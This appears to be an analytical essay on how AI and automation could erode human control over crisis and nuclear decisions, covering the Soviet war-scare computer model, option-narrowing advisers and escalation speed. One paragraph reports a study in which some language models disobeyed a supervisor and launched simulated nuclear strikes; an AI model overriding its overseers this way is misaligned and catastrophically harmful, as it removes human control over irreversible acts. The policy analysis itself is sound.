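A computer can gain influence over a decision without anyone giving it authority. In an early example, the KGB began using a computer model around 1980 to judge whether the United States was gaining enough of a lead to attack. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified report by an intelligence board that advised the American president, analysts entered thousands of economic, political and military measurements, and the model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet experts considered 60% safe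 and anything below 40% dangerous, and by 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to about 45%.

The model affected what leaders heard, though it could not give orders. To supply it with data, Moscow told KGB officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that colleagues who did not believe in the danger still reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports could then make the danger look greater. No public evidence shows that the percentage changed a particular Soviet decision.

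*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires sensing the world, deciding and acting. People can lose control if any of these fails, even if no AI gains it. A leader who keeps the power to decide can therefore still lose control by relying on a distorted picture of the world.

Modern software could affect crisis advice in the same way. Suppose a foreign ministry has 20 possible responses to a crisis and a language model cuts them to three. The leader still chooses freely among the three, and no one's formal powers have changed, but the model has already eliminated the other 17.

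Simulations give some reason to worry about how AI would choose options. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 language models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this. But those models were acting on their own, and an adviser that leaders can ignore is less dangerous.

Judged by the checklist, crisis advice looks almost as easy to keep under human control as nuclear launch. Crises are rare, few people decide, and they usually have hours or days to do it, so a government could have a separate team write its own assessment before seeing the software's. But the checklist leaves out an advantage of nuclear launch, which is that somebody has to give an order and turn a key. Officials would notice if a machine took over those acts, but they might not notice if they gradually stopped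 disagreeing with the software's summaries.

### From conventional war to nuclear decisions

Automation in conventional war could affect nuclear decisions by speeding up the events that lead to them. A president judges a missile warning partly by what has happened over the previous days. If automated forces could turn a border clash into attacks on command posts within hours, the president would have less time to understand the war, and a warning would look more plausible. This would be a particular problem for China, because its low-alert posture depends on having time to fit warheads to missiles as tension rises. Rendall and colleagues also fear that faster warfare could lead governments to delegate nuclear decisions to AI.

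Shared computer systems could have a similar effect. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services includes integrating nuclear command and control. Nuclear commanders would get a fuller picture of a conventional war, but they could also receive errors and any false data an enemy had planted.

Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces directly. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defences almost perfect. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even those of a superintelligent AI. But leaders may act on an unjustified fear. Suppose a leader comes to believe that, because of AI, the risk of being unable to retaliate after waiting has risen from 10% to 50%. Under the rule worked out for Perimeter,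 the certainty needed to launch on a warning then falls from 91% to 67%, even if submarines are no easier to find.

Partly automated attacks on nuclear forces do not inevitably lead to nuclear war. Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia in May 2024, and in Operation Spiderweb they hit airfields housing nuclear-capable bombers. American officials estimated that the operation destroyed about ten aircraft. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it still had its missiles and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. A similar attack by the United States on China would be much more frightening.

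Keeping people in charge of launch would not remove these dangers, because the dangers affect what those people know and how long they have to decide. Limits on conventional automation may therefore improve nuclear safety more than another promise of human control over launch. A government could, for example, require human approval for any strike on an enemy's early-warning radars or missile bases. Such strikes resemble nuclear launch on the checklist because they should be rare, their consequences may be irreversible, and a senior officer can usually spare a few minutes to consider them.

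### Whether a losing state would automate first

Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states losing ground might automate launch, and they treat the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent. The suggestion makes some sense, since a government that expects defeat has less to lose from an accident.

The record gives limited support to the claim that military weakness pushes states to give up human control. China kept its warheads in storage through decades of weakness, and the Soviet Union apparently left officers in Perimeter's bunker. In conventional war, an outgunned Ukraine turned to cheap drones, but Russia has also fielded autonomous weapons, and the United States is creating a command for them. Jamming, money and engineering seem to matter at least as much as weakness.

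A weak state also tends to have poor sensors, which make automation more dangerous, and it can get most of automation's benefit by predelegating launch authority. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting a launch order through after an attack. Authorizing several generals in advance might raise that to 90%, while a machine might raise it to 99%. The generals would provide about four-fifths of the machine's improvement without letting a faulty sensor start a war.

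The claim is more convincing for a ruler who is losing a war and distrusts his generals, since he might accept a flawed machine rather than authorize them in advance to launch. North Korea's law promising "automatic" retaliation shows that at least one government wants to make such a threat, even if it has no machine to carry it out.
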